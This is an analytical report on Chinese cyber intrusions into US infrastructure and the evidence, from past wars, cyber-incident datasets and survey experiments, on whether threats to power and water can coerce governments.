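
### The remark in Geneva

American officials raised the Volt Typhoon intrusions with Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting, reported the following April that the Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the Americans took them as an admission and a warning. The Chinese government publicly denies the intrusions.

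If this was a deterrent threat, it was a poor one, because the remarks, as reported, gave Washington only a vague idea of what to avoid and no assurance that the hackers would hold back if it complied. "Support for Taiwan" could mean selling it weapons, which the United States has done for decades, or sending the fleet to defend it.

The Americans had also raised the subject. Volt Typhoon had been active for more than three years by then, and a government that had gained the access mainly to send a message would probably not have waited for the United States to ask. The Chinese officials may have been justifying something they could no longer plausibly deny. It is unclear whether they were speaking for Xi Jinping or improvising.

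The Americans' reading has some merit. A private hint let Beijing keep its public denial without revealing any of its footholds. The officials it reached already knew from their own investigations that the access was real, so China did not have to prove anything. A remark can also deter even if nobody planned it as a threat. An adviser who had read the report from Geneva would have good reason to warn a president that sending the fleet might leave Hawaii without electricity.

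The meeting is fairly good evidence that some Chinese officials connect the access with Taiwan, but weak evidence that Beijing sought the access as a deterrent. There is no public sign that it made Washington more cautious about Taiwan.

### Closing the gap

Black Lotus Labs has warned hundreds of victims, but Horka told Kapko that its findings are not "a complete census" of Volt Typhoon's activity. The hackers often erase their traces and leave before anyone notices them, and Lumen's researchers can see only part of the internet's traffic. The number of known victims could therefore rise because of more intrusions or better searching, and fall because the hackers had left or become harder to find.

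In their September 2026 report, Ferren and colleagues write that the government and its private partners have limited insight into the scope and methods of China's campaigns, and they make fixing this the first priority. They want Washington to require large technology companies to share what they see, place sensors on the systems that control physical equipment, and set up a national system for passing on warnings in real time. The sensors could help show how often hackers get from an office network to equipment such as pumps, a question the 2024 advisory left open.

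The second part of their remedy is to impose costs, including through more court-approved takedowns. This proposal is part of the wider dispute over American retaliation. They concede that American operations have disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity, and Silent Train, which Black Lotus Labs described publicly a month later, supports that assessment. The third part would make networks cheaper to defend by holding technology companies liable for selling insecure products and requiring the most important sectors to meet minimum standards. The fourth is to rebuild the federal workforce needed to carry out the other three.

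The proposal to make suppliers liable addresses a weakness that utilities would still have if they were better run. Volt Typhoon has broken into equipment from Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and other large suppliers, sometimes through flaws that the suppliers did not know about. A water company that installs every update is still exposed to such flaws. Only the supplier can make them rarer, and every customer benefits when it does. But routers stay in use for many years, so even a strict law would take a long time to change what is installed.

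The smallest organizations have the most trouble meeting minimum standards. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. After Iranian hackers attacked water utilities in 2026, CISA had to advise operators to turn on passwords and take their controllers off the open internet, as Uren notes. That September the White House announced a six-month trial in Texas in which a dozen companies, including Microsoft and Google, would help water utilities find weaknesses. Uren objects that the trial provides no money or staff to fix them. This supports Dakota Cary's doubt that small utilities can keep Chinese hackers out any time soon. Hiring one security specialist for each system, at $100,000 a year, would cost $5 billion a year.

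Washington may not need to protect all 50,000 water utilities equally. If Beijing mainly wants to delay American forces, the most important utilities are the small fraction that serve ports, railways and bases. Defending those first would reduce the military value of an attack and cost much less than defending every utility. It would do less against an attacker who wanted to frighten the public, because such an attacker could also cut off water to towns without bases.

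Ferren and colleagues do not expect even their full program to keep China out. They hope instead to make intrusions more expensive and to stop one break-in from spreading to thousands of other victims, which is a more realistic aim.

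## Wars and incidents in which infrastructure was attacked

Evidence of how countries respond when their power or water fails comes from past wars and smaller attacks, because Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have shut anything down. Most of these cases involve harm already done, whereas holding infrastructure at risk relies on the threat of future harm, and a government may fear a blackout that its population would endure.

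### Bombing civilians and bombing armies

Air campaigns provide the longest record of attacks on infrastructure. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) concluded that bombing makes a government accept the attacker's demands by wrecking its military strategy, and seldom by hurting its economy, people or leaders. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 article about the book, Pape counts 40 campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, five of which he studied closely: Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

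Pape sorts bombing campaigns by how they were supposed to work. Besides punishment and denial, his categories are risk, which raises the damage step by step, and decapitation, which kills or isolates the enemy's leaders. Bombing succeeds as coercion only if the government gives in while it could still fight on. Germany fought until the Allies had overrun it, so the bombing counts as a failed attempt at coercion.

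From 1965 to 1968 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam heavily to make it abandon the insurgency in the South, and it refused. In 1972 a similar campaign killed fewer civilians and destroyed less of the economy, yet the North agreed to negotiate. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which needed supplies and massed troops that aircraft could hit.

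An American expedition to Taiwan would also need supplies and massed forces. Pape's finding therefore counts against a Chinese plan to frighten Americans with blackouts, but much less against a plan to close the ports where the expedition's ships would load. Pape also finds that even denial usually takes almost as long as winning outright.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, statistically analyzed attempts at air coercion from 1917 to 1999. Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians and its type of government made no difference. About a third of the attempts succeeded (19 of 53), according to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

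According to War on the Rocks, Pape's critics found his four categories too mechanistic. Bombing a rail yard can both cut off an army's supplies and terrify the city around it, so scholars have to decide which effect influenced the government. Pape's sample also omits governments that gave in to a credible threat before being bombed, because he compares only campaigns that went ahead.

### Kosovo in 1999

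NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to make Slobodan Milosevic withdraw his forces from Kosovo and admit an international force. In early May its aircraft scattered carbon filaments over switchyards, short-circuiting the equipment and cutting power to about 70 percent of the country. Crews restored much of the supply within a day or so. Later that month NATO hit the grid again, this time with explosives, which did more lasting damage and stopped water pumps. Serbia accepted NATO's main terms on June 3.

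Pape concedes that Kosovo is the one case in a century in which punishing civilians may have worked, but he thinks the threat of a ground invasion better explains why Serbia gave in. The bombing killed about 500 Serb civilians, a modest number by historical standards, and NATO was attacking fewer new strategic targets. Meanwhile, it was widening roads in Albania and had more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Pape also quotes the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who said after meeting Milosevic on June 8 that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. But Serbia had accepted the peace plan on June 3, so the remark is better evidence of why it signed the detailed withdrawal terms on June 9 than of why it accepted the plan.

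Stephen Hosmer's RAND study *The Conflict over Kosovo* (2001) gives more weight to infrastructure, arguing that Milosevic settled mainly because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused, including the destruction of what remained of Serbia's power system and bridges. On this account, the blackouts in May mattered because they showed what might follow, as Schelling would have predicted.

At about the same time, Russia stopped backing Milosevic's position and Kosovo Albanian fighters went on the offensive. One case is not enough to separate the effects of these pressures. But Kosovo does show that a threat to infrastructure can contribute to a concession when the victim cannot retaliate and the attacker has proved it can carry out the threat. China could not count on the United States being unable to retaliate.

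### Ukraine's power grid

Russia attacked Ukraine's grid with malware years before it used missiles. On December 23, 2015, Russian hackers took over control systems at three regional power companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, until crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. On December 17, 2016, malware at a transmission substation cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for just over an hour.

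Russia attached no public demand to either attack. Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, responded by repairing the grid and accusing Russia. The outages suggest that even a capable attacker may disrupt a grid for only a few hours if its staff can still run it manually. Many American utilities rely more on automation and might recover more slowly.

Russia's missile and drone campaign, which began on October 10, 2022, did far more damage. Vladimir Putin called the first wave retaliation for an explosion two days earlier on the bridge linking Russia to Crimea. President Volodymyr Zelensky said about 10 million people were without electricity by mid-November. Between March and August 2024, Russian strikes took out some 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, about half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Hackers played a small part. The security company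 Mandiant reported that a Russian military unit caused an outage in October 2022 by tripping breakers at a substation while missiles were hitting other parts of the grid.

In November 2022, during Russia's strikes on Ukrainian cities, the Kremlin's spokesman said Ukraine's leaders could end the suffering of civilians by meeting Russia's requirements, but they refused. In a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology poll the month before, 86 percent of Ukrainians wanted to continue armed resistance even if the strikes on cities went on, while 10 percent wanted talks to stop the strikes.

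That resolve later weakened. Gallup found that 73 percent of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory in 2022, but only 24 percent did in 2025, when 69 percent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. Blackouts may have contributed, but so did casualties, a failed counteroffensive and doubts about American aid. Wanting talks did not necessarily mean accepting Russia's terms, since about half of Ukrainians in KIIS polls in 2025 still rejected giving up any territory.

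Ukraine in turn attacked Russian refineries with long-range drones. In August 2025 Reuters calculated that the strikes had idled about 17 percent of Russia's refining capacity, and Moscow restricted gasoline exports. Russia kept fighting and never responded to these strikes with nuclear weapons, though its officials had often hinted at nuclear use earlier in the war. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 27, 2026* (2026) cites reports that the strikes had also worsened a fuel shortage in Iran, a country outside the war, by reducing what it could import.

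The refinery strikes gave Ukraine something to trade. In 2024 Ukrainian and Russian officials reportedly discussed, through Qatar, a mutual halt to attacks on energy infrastructure, but the talks stalled after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. In March 2025 Putin agreed with President Trump to pause strikes on energy targets for 30 days, and Ukraine accepted. Each side accused the other of repeated violations, and the pause lapsed in April. In January 2026, during a severe cold spell, Putin agreed at Trump's request not to strike Kyiv for a few days. Heavy strikes on the power system then resumed.

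These truces are the best evidence from Ukraine about bargaining. Russia had shown little interest in stopping attacks on energy while only Ukraine was losing power, but once each side could damage the other's energy supply, both were willing to discuss it. The truces were brief and the wider war continued, so the threat of further damage led both sides to limit attacks on energy but not to make concessions on territory.

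### Threats against power and water in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, comes closer to a test of threats, because President Trump named targets, set deadlines and then held back. On March 21 he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, or lose its power plants, beginning with the largest. Two days later Iran warned that it could strike power plants across the Gulf (Michigan Public, *Iran threatens strikes on Gulf power plants*, 2026). Trump extended the deadline by five days and then by another ten, according to an ABC News timeline (2026).

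| Date in 2026 | American threat or action | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Threat to destroy power plants within 48 hours | Reopen the strait | Iran threatens Gulf power plants, and Trump postpones |
| April 5–7 | Threat to destroy power plants and bridges | Reopen the strait and accept a deal | Iran rejects the demand, then agrees to a two-week ceasefire |
| Mid-July | Strikes on bridges and railways, and a new threat to power plants | Return to talks and loosen control of the strait | Iranian strikes hit power and water plants in Kuwait |
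| August 1 | Planned strikes | Reopen the strait | Trump cancels, and the strait stays restricted |

The April threat is the one most likely to have worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump suspended the attack less than two hours before his final deadline, in return for a two-week ceasefire and the reopening of the strait. Most of Iran's power system was still working, so Tehran still had much to lose. A commentary on Ynet, an Israeli news site, argued that the threat had convinced Iran's leaders that Trump was serious, and that Israeli strikes on bridges, railways and steel plants in the days before had added to the pressure.

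The threat may not deserve all the credit. Iran had rejected the ultimatum two days earlier, said it would fully reopen the strait only after it was compensated for war damage, and continued hitting energy targets in neighboring countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues Ultimatum to Hit Iran Power Plants After Rescue* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump delay the deadline for attacks on Iran’s power plants?* (2026) noted that Trump had already postponed the attack four times. He also called an Iranian ten-point plan a workable basis for talks, so both sides had moved. Five weeks of bombing had also hurt Iran in many other ways.

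The concession did not last. The two governments later signed a memorandum but interpreted its clause on the strait differently, and the memorandum collapsed in July, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026). Iran could close the strait again at any time, much as Beijing could promise not to attack a port and still keep its hackers in the port's network.

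Iran's own threats may have worked better. Iran could not threaten the American grid with missiles, so it threatened countries that host American forces. Most Gulf states get their drinking water from desalination plants, and about three quarters of these plants also generate electricity, according to CSIS's *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?*. A strike on the power units can therefore cut off the water. Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from such plants.

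Iran had already shown that it would retaliate in this way. After Israel bombed Iran's largest gas field on March 18, Iran promptly hit energy sites in Israel and several Gulf states. An Iranian strike on a gas plant in Qatar cut the country's capacity to export liquefied gas by almost 17 percent, and repairs would take three to five years.

In July 2026 the United States attacked bridges and railways around Bandar Abbas, whose port handles about 85 percent of Iran's container traffic. An American official said the purpose was to cut military supply routes. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the strikes as part of an effort to make Iran loosen its control of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran responded by damaging generating units at a Kuwaiti power and water plant. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 17, 2026* (2026) suggests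 that Iran wanted to discourage attacks on its own energy sites. The United States might have considered a bridge on a military supply route a limited target, but Iran's response endangered a third country's water supply.

Accounts differ on whether American forces attacked Iran's power system. As of July 17, the institute had seen no evidence that they had targeted it. According to the Associated Press' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026), Iran's energy ministry that day blamed power shortages in the south partly on "attacks on power infrastructure", but did not identify the equipment hit. In March, Iran's energy minister had claimed that bombs and cyberattacks had damaged dozens of water facilities, according to Terra Daily. Iran had reason to exaggerate such damage, though some of it was probably real.

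The United States did not carry out the general destruction of power plants that Trump had repeatedly threatened. Plausible reasons include fear for the Gulf's water, oil prices, the laws of war and the hope of a deal. On August 1 Trump canceled another round of planned strikes. Some reports said Iran had agreed to reopen the strait, but Iranian media denied it. American and Israeli commanders reportedly learned of the cancellation late, according to JINSA's *Iran War Update* (2026). An opponent can hardly estimate how likely a president is to carry out a threat if the president's own officers don't know whether he will.

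On August 5, Iran was still demanding an end to American attacks, among other conditions, before it would lift its restrictions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 5, 2026* (2026). PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade, enduring electricity cuts* (2026) reported that Iranians were enduring electricity cuts by late November because of an American naval blockade; the cuts came even though not every power plant had been struck.

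A war between China and the United States could follow Iran's pattern of striking neighbors. Beijing might threaten power stations in Japan, Guam and Taiwan before threatening any in California. An ally that fears losing its electricity could refuse to let American forces use its bases.

### The hacked water utilities

While American aircraft were bombing Iran in July, hackers took control of equipment at water utilities in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces an early count by state, which includes 36 incidents in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, by Nikita Shah, puts the total at 12 states and 100 municipalities or more. One hundred systems would be about one in 500 of the country's community water systems.

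The hackers got into poorly protected controllers and changed passwords and network addresses to lock staff out. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. In Clayton County, Georgia, a utility serving 300,000 people lost water pressure but restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

A group called CyberAv3ngers, which American agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility. It said the attacks were a warning to the United States to back down and retaliation for strikes on Iranian infrastructure and the city of Minab. Few cyberattacks come with such a clear message. But by mid-August no American agency had formally blamed Iran for these attacks (GZERO Media, 2026), although in April agencies had attributed earlier disruptions at water utilities to Iranian-affiliated hackers.

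The demand was clear but the harm was small, so we would expect the threat to fail under the inequality that describes when a threat deters. Alex Orleans, a security analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought the hackers wanted to persuade Americans that the war was not worth it, but there is no sign that they succeeded.

Washington's response was milder than one might expect after a foreign attack on the homeland during a war. Trump blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota, and Shah suggests he may have done so to protect the talks with Iran. American strikes on Iran stopped on July 29, during the wave of hacks, and resumed only on August 30, when American forces hit launchers that were about to lay mines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 31, 2026* (2026). The dispute over the strait explains the pause better than the hacking does. No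 public evidence shows that the hacking helped Iran, though Tehran might conclude that it did.

Shah argues that the hacks were opportunistic and should not count as escalation. Iran's leaders may not have ordered them, since the war had damaged their communications and scattered authority among lower-ranking commanders. This argument is reasonable for hacks that led only to boil-water notices, but it would not have stopped a president from retaliating if flooding or contamination had killed people. Manual controls and stored water made such deaths less likely. Shah also expected the United States to respond privately, so the lack of a public response is weak evidence of restraint.

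The evidence from the British case is weaker. The reported four-day shutdown of a power plant came in July, after Britain had let American forces fly "defensive" missions from its bases. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the government described the plant as a small generator and said the wider system was never at risk. SecurityWeek pointed out that most of the coverage relies on one newspaper's account. Nobody is known to have made a demand, and the public learned of the shutdown only weeks later, so it could have put little pressure on Britain. Ministers briefed energy companies about protecting their equipment.

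### The blackout in Caracas

Trump claimed that American hackers blacked out much of Caracas on January 3, 2026, during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and some evidence supports this. The top American general said Cyber Command had taken part in the raid. The New York Times later reported, citing officials, that a cyberattack had cut power to most of the city for a few minutes, and that some areas near the base where Maduro was staying had no power for up to 36 hours. But Venezuelan officials reported physical damage to substations.

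A cyberattack probably caused a blackout, but this has not been proven. The short outage across the city is consistent with hacking, and the longer outages near the base are consistent with bomb damage. Both could have happened.

The United States used the blackout in Caracas to help helicopters reach Maduro. In Schelling's terms this was brute force rather than coercion, because Washington did not offer to restore power if Maduro gave himself up. The operation probably did more to convince other governments of American skill than years of warnings had. But the attackers chose the hour, needed the effect only briefly, and faced a decrepit grid, so Chinese planners would learn little about whether the same hackers could cut off Shanghai's power for a week.

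### Counting cyber incidents

Single cases may be unusual, so political scientists have collected them into datasets. Valeriano, Maness and Jensen compiled the one in which Fischerkeller found no crises. It covers publicly known cyber operations between rival states. For each incident, coders record who attacked whom, the type of target, the purpose (disruption, espionage or lasting damage), the severity on a numerical scale, and whether the victim made a concession.

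*Cyber Strategy* (2018) covers 192 operations from 2000 to 2014. Only 11, about 6 percent, led to a concession, often alongside other kinds of pressure. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Jensen, extends the count to 272 operations through 2016. About a third drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were minor. This is the main statistical support for the Lonergans' view that cyber operations rarely escalate.

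In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov looked for escalation within a war by comparing 1,841 cyberattacks with the fighting in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. They found that the cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the fighting. The newer European Repository of Cyber Incidents covers many more countries and private victims, and records whether governments responded with statements, sanctions or legal action.

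Findings from datasets of cyber incidents depend a good deal on how the incidents are coded. A single campaign against 100 towns can be counted as one incident or as 100, and most entries are spying or vandalism, which nobody would expect to start a war. If American hackers secretly damaged an Iranian network in response to an attack, a coder working from newspapers would record no American retaliation.

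Successful deterrence is harder to account for because it leaves no incident to count. Suppose governments consider 100 cyberattacks. Ninety are mild, each with a 1 percent chance of causing military escalation, and ten are severe, each with a 50 percent chance. If fear deters governments from all ten severe attacks, the dataset will contain about one escalation in 90 attacks. That rate is low because governments avoided the dangerous attacks, but a reader could mistake it for proof that cyberattacks are safe.

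Cyberattacks that cause blackouts matter most here, but researchers widely agree on only three, all Russian attacks on Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. None visibly led Ukraine to expand the war. Three cases are too few to rule out a high risk of escalation, especially since Ukraine was already fighting Russia each time. Even if each attack had a 63 percent chance of causing escalation, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the three did.

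### From unequal wars to two nuclear powers

Serbia, Venezuela and, in 2015, Ukraine had little means of hurting their attackers, who could black out a city without fearing for their own. China and the United States could each retaliate against the other's homeland, which should make both more reluctant to attack first. The later energy truces in Ukraine and the United States' hesitation to attack Iran's power plants fit this.

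Pape also thinks nuclear weapons change the theory, and his reason is much like Schelling's. Even a small chance of nuclear war creates pressure to settle. He expects that the side that cares more about the dispute will do better, and that the dispute will often end in a return to the status quo. A blackout that did not make nuclear war seem more likely would still be the kind of punishment that countries have endured many times.

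The stakes also differ, because Ukrainians were defending their own country and Americans would be defending Taiwan. Few things would have made Ukrainians give up, but the same hardship might weigh more with Americans. In 1984 the United States withdrew its Marines from Lebanon, a few months after a bombing in Beirut killed 241 American service members. But the attack on Pearl Harbor united a divided country behind a war. A Chinese attack on American cities would resemble Pearl Harbor more than Beirut, so it would probably make Americans angry. They would find it easier to heed a threat that Beijing had not yet carried out.

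Two disputes between nuclear-armed neighbors are closer to the U.S.-China case, though neither led to a confirmed attack on a grid. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between it and Pakistan. It said the suspension would last until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan, which denies such support, answered that stopping or diverting its water would be an act of war. Four days of missile and air strikes followed in May, and the treaty remained suspended after the ceasefire. India's threat won no visible concession. India lacks the dams to hold back most of the water quickly, so Pakistan never had to decide how to respond if its canals ran dry.

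In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. That October, a power failure stopped trains in Mumbai and forced hospitals to use generators. The security company Recorded Future later reported that a Chinese-linked group had broken into organizations that run India's grid, but it could not connect the break-ins to the outage. State officials suspected sabotage, India's power minister blamed human error, and China denied involvement.

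If China meant the outage as a warning, the Indian government either missed it or chose not to acknowledge it. Outsiders came to see a Chinese threat in the outage, though it may have been an accident. India did not retaliate with force, and a few months later the two armies pulled back from part of the disputed border under an agreement their commanders had been negotiating since the clash.

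## Survey experiments on how the public would respond

Nobody knows how Indians would have reacted to the Mumbai power failure if they had been sure that China caused it. Researchers study this kind of question with survey experiments. They write several accounts of an attack that differ in one or two features, such as whether hackers or missiles did the damage, and give each respondent one at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and temperament, so if one group wants harsher retaliation, the feature that differed is the likely cause.

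The answers matter for threats against infrastructure because a Chinese plan to frighten Americans out of defending Taiwan would fail if a blackout made them angry enough to demand a war.

### Hackers or missiles

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave almost 1,100 Americans accounts of an attack on infrastructure and asked what retaliation they would support (Good Authority). In the design that Schneider (2018) presented in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, the target is always an American power plant. The nine scenarios combine three means of attack (hackers, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with three results (economic loss, deaths or radioactive fallout).

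When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional, and 62 percent if it was nuclear. The death toll was the same in each case, so support depended on the means of attack as well as the damage.

The size of this effect is uncertain. If the nine groups were equally large, only about 120 people read each account, and chance alone would produce a gap of 13 points or more about 1 time in 25. But Kreps and Schneider found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks across their scenarios, which makes a chance result less likely.

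They offer several explanations. Americans had never seen a cyberattack kill anyone, so respondents may have struggled to imagine how they would feel. People may also assume the culprit is harder to identify, or find hacking less frightening than bombs. Some of these reasons could weaken if a cyberattack did kill people, and the public might then respond less mildly to the next one.

Kreps and Schneider, writing just before the Pentagon published its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, concluded that Americans would see a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive, and argued that this would make a nuclear threat hard to believe. But a president doesn't need public approval to order a nuclear strike, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that a small chance of one could be enough to deter.

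Polling on a real case is consistent with the experiment. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42 percent of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, by hacking or by physical means, after Russia's SolarWinds break-ins. More than two thirds wanted it when pollsters described a Russian-sponsored theft of personal data carried out in person. The comparison is loose because the in-person theft was invented and the two thefts were not identical.

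### When people die

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* tests whether people support retaliation equally after cyber and physical attacks when the attacks kill people. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Four groups each watched a different version of a professionally made television report about an attack on a railway, and a fifth group saw no report. In one version, hackers derailed a train, killing seven passengers. In another, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The other two described the same outcomes but blamed conventional terrorism. Respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes against the attacker from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely).

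| What respondents saw | United States | Britain | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, seven dead | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 |
| Conventional attack, seven dead | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 |
| Cyberattack, money stolen | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 |
| Conventional attack, money stolen | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 |
| No report | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 |

Across the three countries, a cyberattack that only cost money drew the least support for strikes, about 0.4 points less than a deadly conventional attack. A deadly cyberattack drew almost as much support as a deadly conventional one, and Shandler and colleagues conclude that the public treats the two alike when people die.

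That conclusion is a little too strong. In Britain and Israel, support was about a quarter of a point lower after the deadly cyberattack, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among Americans the two scores were nearly identical, but none of the differences between the American groups was statistically significant. Nationality mattered far more than the attack, since Israelis scored more than a point higher than Britons whatever they had watched.

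The people who saw no report wanted retaliation about as much as those who saw the deadliest attacks. Shandler and colleagues found in a follow-up survey that such respondents had pictured an attack with many casualties. This suggests that an unspecified threat could lead people to imagine something worse than the attacker can deliver. Researchers also have to describe the damage, because otherwise respondents who read about hackers may picture a very different disaster from those who read about missiles.

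Deaths also mattered in other experiments. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American deaths sharply raised support for airstrikes after a cyberattack. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an attack at once and estimates the effect of each. They found that Americans generally prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but accept harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage increase.

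Shandler and colleagues describe a threshold at the first deaths, whereas Leal and Musgrave, quoted in Atherton's *Ladder Theory Part II*, see "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". The railway experiment cannot settle this because it compared no deaths with seven, and a sudden jump at the first death would look the same as a steady rise.

The difference matters for a blackout because much of the harm would come only after backup power ran out, as in the RAND scenario. Americans might treat the outage as an expensive nuisance at first and want missile strikes a few days later, even though the attacker had done nothing more. An attacker counting on the mild reactions to non-lethal cyberattacks would have to be confident of restoring power before the outage became lethal.

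### An uncertain culprit

People who hear that hackers caused a disaster may doubt that investigators know who the hackers were. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) separated the effect of this doubt from that of the means of attack by varying the weapon, the damage, how soon investigators discovered the attack, and how sure the investigators were of the culprit. Late discovery and doubtful attribution reduced support for retaliation more than the other factors did, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks.

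This finding suggests another explanation for Kreps and Schneider's results. Americans may react mildly to cyberattacks partly because they associate hacking with secrecy. If so, their reaction would be much less mild once China claimed responsibility, which it would have to do to get concessions. The reaction might stay milder if China disguised an attack on a port as a technical fault.

Hedgecock and Sukin also found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the attack, which conflicts with the studies in which deaths affected support. The findings may conflict because people want some response to almost any attack and use the damage to decide how harsh it should be. The surveys differ in too many ways to confirm this.

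Doubt about who carried out a cyberattack probably protects China less than it would protect a friendly country. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between diplomatic, economic and military responses while varying the suspect and the level of certainty. Respondents were less supportive of retaliation when the suspect's responsibility was less certain, but they gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. They relied on what they already thought of the suspected country; as Shandler put it in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), people "use mental shortcuts to make decisions". In a crisis over Taiwan, those shortcuts would probably lead most Americans to blame China for a cyberattack.

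### Future officers

Most of these respondents were ordinary members of the public. Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026) instead surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, nearly all of whom will become officers. The cadets read that either a cyberattack or an armed attack had caused 12 casualties in Somalia, four of them American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor.

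About 41 percent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. This difference does not show that the cyberattack made them more aggressive, because Sukin and Hedgecock counted a physical strike as escalation after a cyberattack but not after an armed attack. The response options also left less room to escalate after an armed attack. When the attackers were Iranian-sponsored insurgents, the gap was 45 percentage points, and cadets choosing at random would have produced a gap of 14.

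A majority of cadets wanted a military response in every version. With casualties held equal, a cyberattack did not reduce that majority, but it did change the kind of response they chose. Many preferred to hack back, though a third still chose physical force. Few future officers seem to think the military should leave a cyberattack that causes casualties to diplomats.

Using a proxy protected the sponsor from retaliation more than using hackers did. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, whether armed or cyber, 27 percent of cadets wanted a physical strike on Iran. Only 7 percent did when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, even though 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the ties were strong. Beijing might similarly limit retaliation by working through a criminal gang, but an attack in Somalia is a poor guide to what Americans would accept at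 home, and Iran, unlike China, has no nuclear weapons.

### Backing down or striking back

Respondents' opposition to airstrikes would not necessarily help China, because someone can oppose bombing a Chinese airfield and still want the fleet to defend Taiwan. After SolarWinds, 42 percent of Americans preferred sanctions and 9 percent a public denunciation, while only 6 percent opposed responding at all. To benefit, Beijing would need Americans to concede something, and few of these survey questions offered concession as an option.

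The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports the most reassuring result. In an experiment with 800 online respondents, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred offensive options. This is good evidence that many people do not immediately choose force, but choosing to de-escalate a dispute is not the same as conceding it.

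Whether a frightened public would concede depends partly on which emotion prevails. Shandler and colleagues cite earlier research in which fear made people favor precautions and lowered their support for military action, while anger made them want revenge. The railway reports in their own experiment increased both emotions by similar amounts, but they argue that it was anger that led people who watched an attack to support strikes.

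This effect was small. Watching a news clip about a cyberattack raised anger by 0.66 points on a six-point scale, and each extra point of anger was associated with 0.15 points more support for strikes, so anger added about 0.10 points of support (0.66 × 0.15). Respondents' average anger was only 2.2 out of 6 after a clip in which hackers killed seven people, which suggests that a news clip evokes little of what people feel after a real attack.

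The respondents' anger was not assigned at random either, so angry people may have favored strikes for some other reason. *Terrified or Enraged?* addresses this problem by encouraging different emotions in 5,499 Americans who read news of terrorist attacks. Induced anger increased their wish to punish and retaliate. Anger was also the main emotion in social media posts after 16 real attacks in the United States. These findings are better evidence that an attack on Americans would produce demands for revenge, although terrorism differs from a blackout that a foreign government offers to end.

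Lauren Sukin and Sam Seitz have designed a survey that comes closer to the choice Beijing would want to influence. According to the University of Oxford, American adults read about conventional or nuclear attacks on military bases, nuclear facilities or civilian facilities in the United States, then say whether they prefer concession or retaliation.

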